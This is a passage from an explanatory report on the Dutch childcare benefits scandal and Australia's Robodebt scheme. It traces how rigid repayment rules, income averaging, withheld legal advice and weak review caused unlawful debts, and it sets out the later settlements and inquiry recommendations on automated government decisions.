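In principle, several officials could correct a mistake in a parent's case. The first was the caseworker, who could legally approve a flagged application and usually saw it before the new payment went out. But caseworkers did not know why the model had flagged an application, so they could not tell whether the suspicion made sense. The benefit had so many conditions that a thorough check was likely to find some fault, which would then seem to confirm the suspicion. Once a caseworker found a fault, the all-or-nothing rule did not allow a smaller correction.

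A parent who disagreed could lodge an objection, the Dutch form of internal review. The department handled objections slowly and did not keep them independent enough of the official who had made the first decision. Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong. According to Amnesty International, those who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Checks also took staff away from objections. In December 2018, on her second day as director of benefits, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks because the people who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year on checks for the fraud business case.

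The department also had lawyers who were supposed to make sure it applied the law correctly. In March 2017 one of them, technical coordinator Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo to the management team about the CAF 11 case, setting out the department's errors and recommending that it compensate the parents. The managers decided instead to keep investigating the parents one by one before making any offer. The Dutch House of Representatives found that the department's legal adviser had been unable to advise from an independent position.

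Nobody passed the memo on to Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers as state secretary. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 and also called for compensation. A few weeks later Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later testified under oath that this answer was idiotic. When members of parliament eventually asked for the memo, the government at first withheld its most important parts. The full text came out in the autumn of 2020, after a member of the inquiry committee read the legal advice aloud at a public hearing.

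Palmen had the expertise and had seen the evidence. She could recommend a different outcome but could not impose it, and the managers who could were responsible for the decisions she criticised.

### The courts

Parents could also go to court, where the Council of State's judicial division made the final decision. In a series of rulings, including one in August 2011, it accepted the department's strict reading of the law and held that judges did not have to consider whether the repayment was proportionate to the error.

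One of these rulings stopped a more lenient plan. In October 2012 officials warned Weekers that parents in the De Appelbloesem case faced demands about as high as a normal annual salary. Weekers preferred to ask them only for the unpaid contributions, and on 17 December officials sent him a detailed proposal to do so, which he approved. Two days later the Council of State ruled in a similar case that the department had been right to set the benefit at zero. The officials then advised full recovery, Weekers agreed, and the department began collecting in June 2013.

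As an exception, the same ruling let parents keep the benefit if they and the childminder had agreed beforehand that the childminder would return their contribution as a gift. Two families could therefore pay nothing for the same care, and only the one without such an agreement would have to repay a year's benefit.

Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the judicial division, later explained to parliament that everyone had regarded the legislation as mandatory, according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*. He also said the tax administration had always told the judges that it would arrange a payment plan, so they did not realise that the repayments were ruining people. He admitted that they should have asked more questions. The judges had relied on these payment plans, but many parents could not get one because of the intent or gross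 negligence label.

Lower-court judges in Rotterdam had raised concerns about the problem in 2014, and van Ettekoven called it "extremely regrettable" that the Council of State had not taken them up then. Some time before the Ombudsman's report in 2017, the Council condemned the way the department stopped payments in CAF 11, but it kept the all-or-nothing reading until 23 October 2019. Parliament had not amended the repayment rules in the meantime, so the earlier reading cannot have been the only possible one.

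Two law professors who assisted the parliamentary inquiry disagreed about how much freedom the earlier rulings had left the department. Professor Marseille thought the department could still have chosen a milder policy and that the judges would probably have accepted one, especially if it had done so from the start. Professor Zijlstra thought the rulings left it almost no legal room. Even if Zijlstra was right, ministers could have proposed changing the law. In late 2014 the tax administration itself suggested reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, and Wiebes supported the idea. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs did not want the change, and by 2015 Wiebes and his staff had stopped pursuing it. The cabinet introduced proportionate repayments in December 2019.

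### How many people were affected

The number of people known to be affected grew as investigators looked beyond CAF 11. The Ombudsman's 2017 report concerned 232 families. By December 2019 the government had recognised 287 parents in the same case. In March 2020 it reported that between 25,000 and 35,000 people had received the intent or gross negligence label between 2012 and 2019. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received compensation. The 42,000 included some people whose cases the government had not yet assessed.

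In 2020 the government also examined a random sample of the labels and concluded that 94% were unjustified by 2020 standards. Some lacked clear evidence of intent or gross negligence. In other cases, officials had not properly recorded their reason or had not told the parents about it. Some of these parents may still have owed money, as may some of the people in Michigan's 85%.

People on low incomes and people with an immigrant background were overrepresented among the victims. The nationality indicator and the officials' own searches by nationality are possible causes. The all-or-nothing rule could also have produced part of the difference by itself, because it created the largest debts for the poorest parents, who more often belonged to ethnic minorities. The overrepresentation alone is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

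Statistics Netherlands reported in 2021 that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020. This figure does not show how many of the placements resulted from the scandal. Debt can break up a family, but families with other serious problems may also be more likely to make administrative mistakes. In 2022 the agency compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal and found no indication that the scandal had, on average, made child protection measures more likely, though debt may still have been decisive in some families.

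### Whether it was an algorithm scandal

Amnesty International focuses on the risk model. It argues that the model treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion, and that neither officials nor parents could challenge a score they could not understand. But it does not blame the model for everything, calling it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023) records that Reinier van Zutphen, the National Ombudsman, testified under oath on 5 October 2023 before a second parliamentary inquiry, which later published *Blind voor mens en recht*. "They were not automated decisions," he said of the fines and sanctions that the government imposed on alleged fraudsters. "Someone purposefully made that decision" (translation by NL Times). He held everyone responsible, from the minister to the person who wrote the letters.

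The two views are largely compatible because they concern different steps. Amnesty explains how a parent could come under suspicion and why a foreign parent was more likely to. Van Zutphen explains what happened next, when officials demanded documents, cancelled the benefit and refused a payment plan.

The order of events supports van Zutphen on the size of the debts. The department adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before it had the model, and the De Appelbloesem parents would have faced the same demands if the model had never existed. Without the rule, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged would still have suffered delay and discrimination, but if the check found €300 missing, she would have had to repay a few hundred euros at most.

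It is harder to say how many victims the model selected. If caseworkers received 100 flagged applications a month, they would have received about 7,200 over six years, far fewer than the 42,000 parents who had come forward by 2021. In the department's other description, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, which allows for a larger number. The claim that the model did not select CAF cases comes from the tax administration. In 2017 it had told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and in 2019 it admitted that this statement had been wrong or incomplete. The 2020 parliamentary inquiry said little about the model, but risk profiles were outside its remit, so this is not evidence that the model selected few victims.

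Automation also contributed to the scandal in less visible ways. Computers awarded most benefits without human involvement. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered this necessary because of the number of decisions, and lawful because the software applied fixed legal conditions. Automatic awards got money to parents quickly, but a mistake could go unnoticed until the parent had spent a year's benefit. The cabinet had also left out the hardship clause so that the department could run like a machine.

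The term "algorithm scandal" therefore fits the discriminatory selection of applicants but is misleading for the affair as a whole. It also implies that the remedy was to add a human check to the risk model, which would have changed little because an official already examined every application the model flagged. That official needed to know why the application had been flagged, and needed permission to respond to a €300 error in proportion to its size.

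## Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Before 2015, Australian welfare officers who suspected an overpayment found out what the person had actually earned before asking for money back. Robodebt removed most of that work. The Federal Court found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The software was rules-based, and the calculation behind the false debts was a simple division.

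### The check that officers used to make

People on benefits report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, which was then part of the Department of Human Services. Employers tell the tax office what they pay their staff. The department had compared the two sets of records for years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, published a report in July 2023 whose overview describes how the department used to handle mismatches. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints that overview.

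Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person to see whether there was a ready explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment records. The department would consider raising a debt only after these steps. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that they did so "relatively seldom". They usually had the person's agreement, and other information suggested that the average would be reliable.

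These officers could see the evidence and conclude that there was no debt, and they acted before the department demanded any money. But the method was expensive, and officers could examine only a small share of the hundreds of thousands of mismatches in the records.

### What the 2015 budget changed

The coalition government elected in 2013 had promised to control spending and reduce debt. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government expected the welfare package in that May's budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from a measure then called Employment Income Matching, which became Robodebt.

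The measure covered 866,857 mismatches from the three financial years between 2010 and 2013, or about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times as many as officers had been examining. The government later extended it to the years up to 2017–18. The plan relied on the assumption that the unexamined files contained large debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the 20,000 files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

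Human Services could not review so many cases by the old method, so it made recipients do the checking that officers had done. The system sent each person a letter about the mismatch, with instructions to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system averaged the figure, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The department could then deduct the money from current benefits, take it from a tax refund or bank account, or send debt collectors.

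Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, as the systems in Michigan and the Netherlands did. It reached back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some former employers who might have supplied records had gone out of business, and some people were too embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on welfare.

The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to direct people back to the website. It ran pilots and a manual version in 2015, then opened the online platform to small groups in July 2016. In September it began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the earlier versions or tested the screens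 on users. The platform sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice because it failed to match the employer's name.

In the manual version of 2015, staff rather than software handled the cases, but they still relied on the tax office's figure to raise a debt when the person did not respond. Putting an officer back in charge of each case would therefore not have been enough to prevent false debts, because the department had changed what it accepted as proof.

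### How averaging created a debt

Income averaging treats a year's income as if the person had earned it evenly across every fortnight, much as Michigan had spread quarterly wages across weeks. Suppose Erin earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 on unemployment benefit, truthfully reporting that she has earned nothing. Her employer tells the tax office it paid her A$26,000 during the year. Averaging spreads that sum over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each.

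Suppose also that the benefit has an income test that ignores the first A$104 a fortnight, takes away 50 cents for every dollar between A$104 and A$254, and takes away 60 cents for every dollar above that. On an income of A$1,000, the reduction would be:

- A$150 × 0.50 = A$75.00
- A$746 × 0.60 = A$447.60
- total: A$522.60

The system therefore calculates that Erin was overpaid A$522.60 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and owes A$6,793.80. A 10% penalty raises the demand to about A$7,473. She actually owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she received a benefit.

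The size of the error depended on the employment dates the employer reported, because the system usually averaged income over that period. If Erin's employer had reported the exact 13 fortnights, the system would have calculated A$2,000 a fortnight while she was working and nothing afterwards, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging over the full year was also accurate for people who earned the same wage all year.

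Many people on benefits do not have such a wage. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full-time over the summer and studies for the rest of the year has an income pattern much like Erin's.

Replying to the letter did not necessarily help. If Erin had logged on, she would have seen her employer's name and the A$26,000, both correct, and might well have confirmed them. The system would then have averaged that amount. The screen carried no warning of this, and the debt notice did not explain the calculation.

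Others never saw the letter, because the department sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer used. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By 27 January 2017, according to its figures, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

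### Why the debts were unlawful

The debts were unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 made a person's benefit depend on their actual income in each fortnight. To claim a debt, the government had to show that the person had been overpaid. An annual income total was not enough to show this because it did not establish what the person had earned in the fortnights concerned.

Under the declaration Murphy made in 2021, a debt was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data to assume that the person earned more in a fortnight than they had reported. This applied where the government had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight, and no other evidence to support the assumption.

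A debt could therefore be invalid even if the amount was right. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported less did owe money, but the department could not lawfully demand it until it had some reason to believe that the earnings were steady. The government argued in the class action that some of the people it was refunding had been overpaid. The A$1.763 billion is the total the government claimed without a legal basis, and people may have owed an unknown part of it.

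Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act treats a computer's decision as the Secretary's own, but it did not make the debts valid, because the Secretary could not lawfully have raised them on this evidence either.

Averaging also defeated the purpose of the law. Parliament had tied benefits to fortnightly income so that people would get help when they earned little or nothing. Averaging treated Erin as if she had been earning during the months when she had no job.

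The 10% penalty had even less support. It required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income, and an income average could not show that. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for the penalty when designing the scheme. Nor had anyone considered which legal power allowed the department to demand information from people. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us" without citing a power.

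### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services ran the payments, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. When Human Services first raised the idea in late 2014, Social Services asked its own lawyers, who replied that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff warned at the same time that debts calculated this way might be wrong. Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Human Services compliance branch, was also concerned that the proposal was going forward untested.

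The minister, Morrison, received a briefing dated 12 February 2015 that included Social Services' view that the measure would need a change in the law. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was required and that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income. The proposal did not mention averaging. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March.

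No change to the plan in those weeks could explain the difference. The number of reviews was the same, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer used averaging. A bill to permit averaging would have had to retrospectively change the terms of benefits people had received years earlier, and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

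Two inquiries later examined who was responsible. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers who were preparing the submission. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or by Kathryn Campbell, then Secretary of Human Services. The two findings about Morrison are compatible because a minister's failure to ask an obvious question is not necessarily corrupt.

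The lawyers had identified the central defect before the government sent the first letter but, like Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands, they could only advise. Cabinet could have stopped the plan but did not see their advice.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry of 2017

By Christmas 2016, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard of the debt from a collector. There was also a report of a young man's suicide. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services explaining why averaging produced wrong figures. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, and ministers defended the system in the media as a way to recover taxpayers' money.

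The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation the same month, partly into whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services then obtained a second legal opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, who advised that the department could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given the chance to provide information but had not. The opinion cited no statute or case, and the Royal Commission found that the lawyer had written it under pressure.

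Social Services at first gave the Ombudsman the 2017 legal advice but held back the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, so legislation was no longer needed. This was false, because the plan had always included that opportunity. The officials did not send the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the advice concerned the same scheme.

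The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because important admissions they had made were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient. The Royal Commission had made a similar finding against Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that her conduct was corrupt.

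In a report of April 2017, the Ombudsman criticised many technical faults in the system but did not question its legal authority. The Ombudsman said the rules in the software accurately captured the requirements of law and policy, and that the debts were accurate on the information available. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the text. For the next two years ministers and officials cited the report against journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee.

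Deception was only part of the explanation. The Royal Commission called the 2017 advice and the accompanying story "uncompelling" and also found deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes. Anyone comparing the two opinions could have noticed that only one discussed the legislation. The Ombudsman could not have overturned a debt, but an adverse report would have made it much harder for ministers to continue the scheme.

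Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help repair the system. PwC had nearly finished a critical report when the work stopped. The department paid the rest of the contract but never received the report.

### Tribunal decisions that changed one case at a time

A person with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the predecessor of today's Administrative Review Tribunal. Unlike the lawyers and the Ombudsman, it could set the debt aside. But appealing took confidence and some idea of how the department had calculated the debt, which was almost impossible to work out from its documents.

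From 2016 the tribunal began to question averaging, and on 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat as a member, ruled that it was unlawful. He later told The Canberra Times that it had been "a simple issue" (*Like reading your own obituary*). According to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, this was the first of five such decisions by Carney. Murphy counted about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017 that rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt.

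When Human Services lost a case, it did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, from which the question could have gone to a court. It obtained other evidence for that one person, recalculated the debt as the tribunal had directed, and kept averaging everybody else's income despite the tribunal's reasoning. The law required the Secretary of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Under an agreement between the two departments, Human Services should have referred cases with significant legal errors, but it rarely did. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, other people with the same kind of debt could not easily find out about them.

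If Human Services had appealed, it would have risked a ruling that applied to the whole scheme. When it accepted a loss at the first level of review, it lost only that debt. Merits review therefore worked for the people who used it but had almost no effect on the hundreds of thousands of others.

In mid-2018, one tribunal decision did prompt Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In that decision, another tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney. The firm's draft advice arrived in August and said that the law did not permit the department to determine someone's benefit by averaging tax data. Nobody asked the firm to finalise the draft, and the averaging continued for another 15 months.

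### Redesigns that kept the average

Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, lists four versions of the scheme in its staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*: the manual process of 2015; the Online Compliance Intervention of 2016; Employment Income Confirmation, which replaced the original online system in early 2017; and Check and Update Past Income, which applied to people who received their first letter in or after October 2018.

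The later versions were better. The online system had worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries, so people were more likely to reach someone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, found the letters and screens clearer and the manual procedures fairer. The department had also published guidance on using its legal powers to obtain income records for people who could not get them themselves, which restored part of what compliance officers had done before 2015.

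The requirement to find evidence before raising a debt had not been restored. If a difference remained unexplained, the agency still used the average. An officer could now help Erin look for her payslips, but if they found none, she would still get the bill for A$6,794.

Most people affected by the scheme encountered it after the 2017 reforms. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government cites 681,292 reviews under Employment Income Confirmation alone. The reforms made the process easier to deal with, but the department applied the same unlawful method to many more people.

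The Ombudsman had raised the legality of averaging again in 2018. Human Services answered that it used the best available evidence, and that it averaged income only when the person had not provided any. It then persuaded the Ombudsman to leave the question out of the 2019 report. That report did make recommendations about averaging, but these aimed to improve what the agency told people about it, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*.

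### Amato and the end of averaging

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not prove a debt against someone whose income had varied. The department recalculated the debt on other evidence, hoping that a result of zero would end the case without a ruling on its method, much as it had done after losing in the tribunal. It also agreed to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who in September 2019 reached essentially the same conclusion as the in-house lawyers had in 2014.

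On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged tax data. An email to staff, obtained by The New Daily (2019), said they would now need "additional proof". Eight days later the government settled the second case, Amato, by consenting to a declaration that the debt was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that the money was owed. Because the government conceded, the court never heard a contested argument about averaging.

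Unlike tribunal review, judicial review could lead to a public ruling on the method, and that prospect forced the government to get legal advice it could not ignore.

### The Prygodicz settlement

Katherine Prygodicz and five others led a class action that began on the day of the November announcement. The government at first conceded that averaging gave it no legal basis for the debts but insisted that it could keep the money of people who had actually been overpaid. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that this defence was bound to fail. The government then promised to refund everything it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel any unpaid balances.

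The government settled the class action that November, on the first day of the trial, for A$112 million including legal costs. Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The money was in effect interest on the sums the government had wrongly held, and about 394,000 people were to share it, so the average payment was less than A$300. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 group members got nothing, mostly because their debts had been calculated from payslips and bank statements. Published totals differ partly because not all group members had unlawful debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

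Murphy called the affair a "shameful chapter" and thought the ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a massive blunder. Given the evidence then before the court, A$112 million looked like a good result.

### The Knox settlement

The Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that officials had committed misfeasance in public office, meaning that the officials knew that, or did not care whether, their conduct was unlawful and would probably harm people. The parties reached an agreement in July 2025.

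The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million in addition to the earlier A$112 million settlement. This includes up to A$475 million for compensation, of which A$35 million is for the company that funded the appeal, as well as up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the old approval and approved the new terms on 23 June 2026, calling Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration".

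People can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss if they repaid a debt based wholly on averaging, or if the department later recalculated their debt and found that it had taken too much. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss that the scheme covers. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. People whose debts never involved averaging still get nothing.

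If Erin had repaid her A$6,794, she would have received it back after 2020, with a small payment under the first settlement, and would now qualify for at least A$1,750 if she had registered. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a registration deadline of 6 March 2026, although Beach later admitted people who registered by 15 May. About 116,000 people had registered by the hearing. Some group members objected to this requirement because many of those affected were unlikely to realise they had to act, and it had not applied in 2021. Any compensation left over will go back to the government.

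Parliament also had to stop the compensation from reducing recipients' benefits. A bill introduced on 10 September 2026 exempts the payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits, and from rules that allow the government to recover compensation. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed on 17 September and became law the next day. On the estimates Beach accepted, the administrator will finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028.

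## What the inquiries found and recommended, 2017 to 2024

Official inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal began to report in 2017, when both governments were still collecting the debts. The early investigators relied heavily on what the agencies chose to tell them. Later investigators could question ministers under oath, and blamed cabinets, lawyers and courts as well as the agencies that ran the systems. Most of their recommendations concerned lawful authority, explanations, review and outside audit. They said much less about having a person approve each automated decision.

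### What investigators could compel

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, it already had the power to demand information but relied on the agencies to search their own files. It could also ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for its opinion on a question of law, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), which gave it a way to test whether income averaging was lawful. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites the Royal Commission's finding of a culture of "keeping in with government", in which the Ombudsman's office left strong powers unused.

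The Dutch National Ombudsman's report of August 2017 covered the few hundred families in the CAF 11 case. The first broader official conclusion came in November 2019, when a government advisory committee found that the tax administration had been institutionally biased in its treatment of these parents. In March 2020 the committee and government auditors reported that the problems went well beyond CAF 11.

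The Dutch House of Representatives set up its own inquiry in July 2020. The committee heard ministers and senior officials under oath, but it had less than six months, and its remit excluded lower-ranking officials, compensation and parliament's role. Ministries sent it documents slowly and sometimes incompletely.

In February 2022 the House began a full parliamentary inquiry, its strongest instrument. Witnesses, including ministers, must appear and can face prosecution for perjury. The Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023. It examined fraud policy across social security, as well as the risk profiles and parliament's conduct, both of which the earlier committee had to leave aside. An early election reduced its membership from eight to three before it reported, but all eight had worked on the conclusions.

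Australia's Royal Commission began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Using these powers, it obtained the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice, which the Ombudsman had not received.

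### The Dutch reports

*Unprecedented injustice*, which the first committee published in December 2020, concluded that the tax administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. Cabinet and parliament had passed an inflexible law without a hardship clause. The tax administration had run the benefit as a mass process and ignored individual circumstances. The courts had helped to maintain a harsher application of the law than the law required, and until October 2019 they had set aside the general principles of good administration that should protect people in need.

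The committee's other main complaint was that ministers had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete or wrong answers, and that officials had sometimes shaped what they released to get a particular legal or political result. Officials had also stretched an exemption that protects civil servants' personal policy views. The committee wanted the government to repair its record-keeping as a priority. Otherwise it prescribed little, and called on each of the state bodies involved in the failures to work out how to prevent a repetition.

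Parliament also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which cannot compel evidence or bind a government. In October 2021 the commission found serious and systemic failings in every branch of government. But it considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state whose safeguards had worked in the end. It suggested that the Dutch consider some form of constitutional review, because Article 120 of their constitution bars courts from ruling on whether acts of parliament are constitutional.

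The tax administration adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, and the Council of State did not abandon it until 2019.

The second parliamentary committee, however, concluded in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, that the underlying patterns persisted, and that "it could happen again tomorrow". The law had made people responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and then treated their mistakes as fraud. Budget cuts had led agencies to pay for checks out of the money they recovered, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. The committee also blamed members of parliament and journalists for driving the demand for toughness.

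The inquiry recommended testing laws against the constitution before and after they pass, giving the data protection authority a larger budget, and making the government legally liable when it discriminates. It also recommended moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary, which would separate the judges who hear benefit disputes from the body that advises on bills. Finally, it called for better legal aid and the abolition of the benefits system.

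One recommendation was a right to personal contact with the government. This would have helped parents who could not find out which document was missing. But an official who answers the telephone may have no more power to change a decision than the Arkansas nurses had.

### What the Royal Commission concluded about automation

Holmes wrote that her inquiry had shown how things can go wrong "through venality, incompetence and cowardice". Much of her July 2023 report concerned the officials and ministers who developed, approved and defended Robodebt, but she also examined the loss of human checks in a chapter on automation.

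That chapter found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the 2016 online system calculated debts and notified people of them, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes it. The department therefore issued debts based on wrong data without any review. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes another conclusion, that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission also called the system extremely rigid, because coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

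CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a passage in which the Robodebt royal commission blamed not only automation but also insufficient care in design, missing or neglected design frameworks, and the suppression of concerns. The commission also criticised the politics behind the scheme. The evidence was that welfare fraud was minuscule, but ministers had given a different impression over the years. Holmes doubted that institutional repairs alone would be enough, because the culture of a public service depends on the government of the day.

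### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 asked the federal government to consider changing the law to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Wherever the government uses automated decision-making:

- people affected should have a clear path to seek review;
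- departmental websites should tell people that the department uses automation and explain in plain language how the process works;
- the government should make business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

Business rules are the instructions the software follows. If the department had published Robodebt's averaging rule, a welfare lawyer could have recognised the problem without seeing anyone's file. A plain-language explanation would also have warned someone like Erin before she confirmed her annual income.

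However, the explanation in Recommendation 17.1 is a general one on a website and doesn't cover how the system reached a particular person's result. Under Recommendation 10.1, which partly fills this gap, Services Australia should explain its processes clearly when it communicates with recipients.

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine the technical side of a system and its effects, including fairness, bias and how easily people can use it. Carney reports that the candidates included a stronger Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (the privacy and freedom of information regulator) and a new AI safety commissioner.

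Unlike a tribunal or court, an auditor of this kind could examine a system before anyone complained. But the recommendation mentions only monitoring and auditing, so the body might not have the power to stop a system or cancel the debts it had raised.

### Legal advice, complaints and appeals

Most of the other recommendations on human checks would strengthen people and institutions whose warnings had failed to stop Robodebt. The legal recommendations cover every stage from a department's lawyers to cabinet. Under them, every new budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question should accompany the proposal to ministers. The proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. These rules would have made it harder to keep the 2014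 advice from cabinet.

The Royal Commission also wanted departments to train their lawyers to protect their independence and to cite statutes and cases, which were missing from the 2017 opinion. Within three months of receiving draft advice, a department should either have it finalised or record why it will not. This recommendation responds to the unfinished 2018 Clayton Utz draft.

The Royal Commission recommended that agency heads and their staff be legally required to use their best endeavours to assist an Ombudsman investigation. It also recommended giving the Ombudsman a power, like the Auditor-General's, to access an agency's records directly rather than depend on officials to find them. It said the Ombudsman should keep a log of communications with the agency under investigation.

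These measures address concealment but do less about the reluctance Carney describes, because an office that does not use its existing powers may not use new ones either.

The tribunal recommendations would make it harder for an agency to lose a case without publicity and continue the same practice. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia and Social Services identify decisions that raise significant legal or policy questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal publish first-level welfare decisions with important legal conclusions. If the tribunal had done so in 2017, people with averaged debts could have found and cited Carney's ruling. The Commission also wanted the government to restore the Administrative Review Council, which had lost its funding, or set up a similar body.

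Under Recommendation 18.1, Services Australia should normally not begin or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it. This would let a reviewer act before the agency took the person's tax refund, though it would not prevent false debts.

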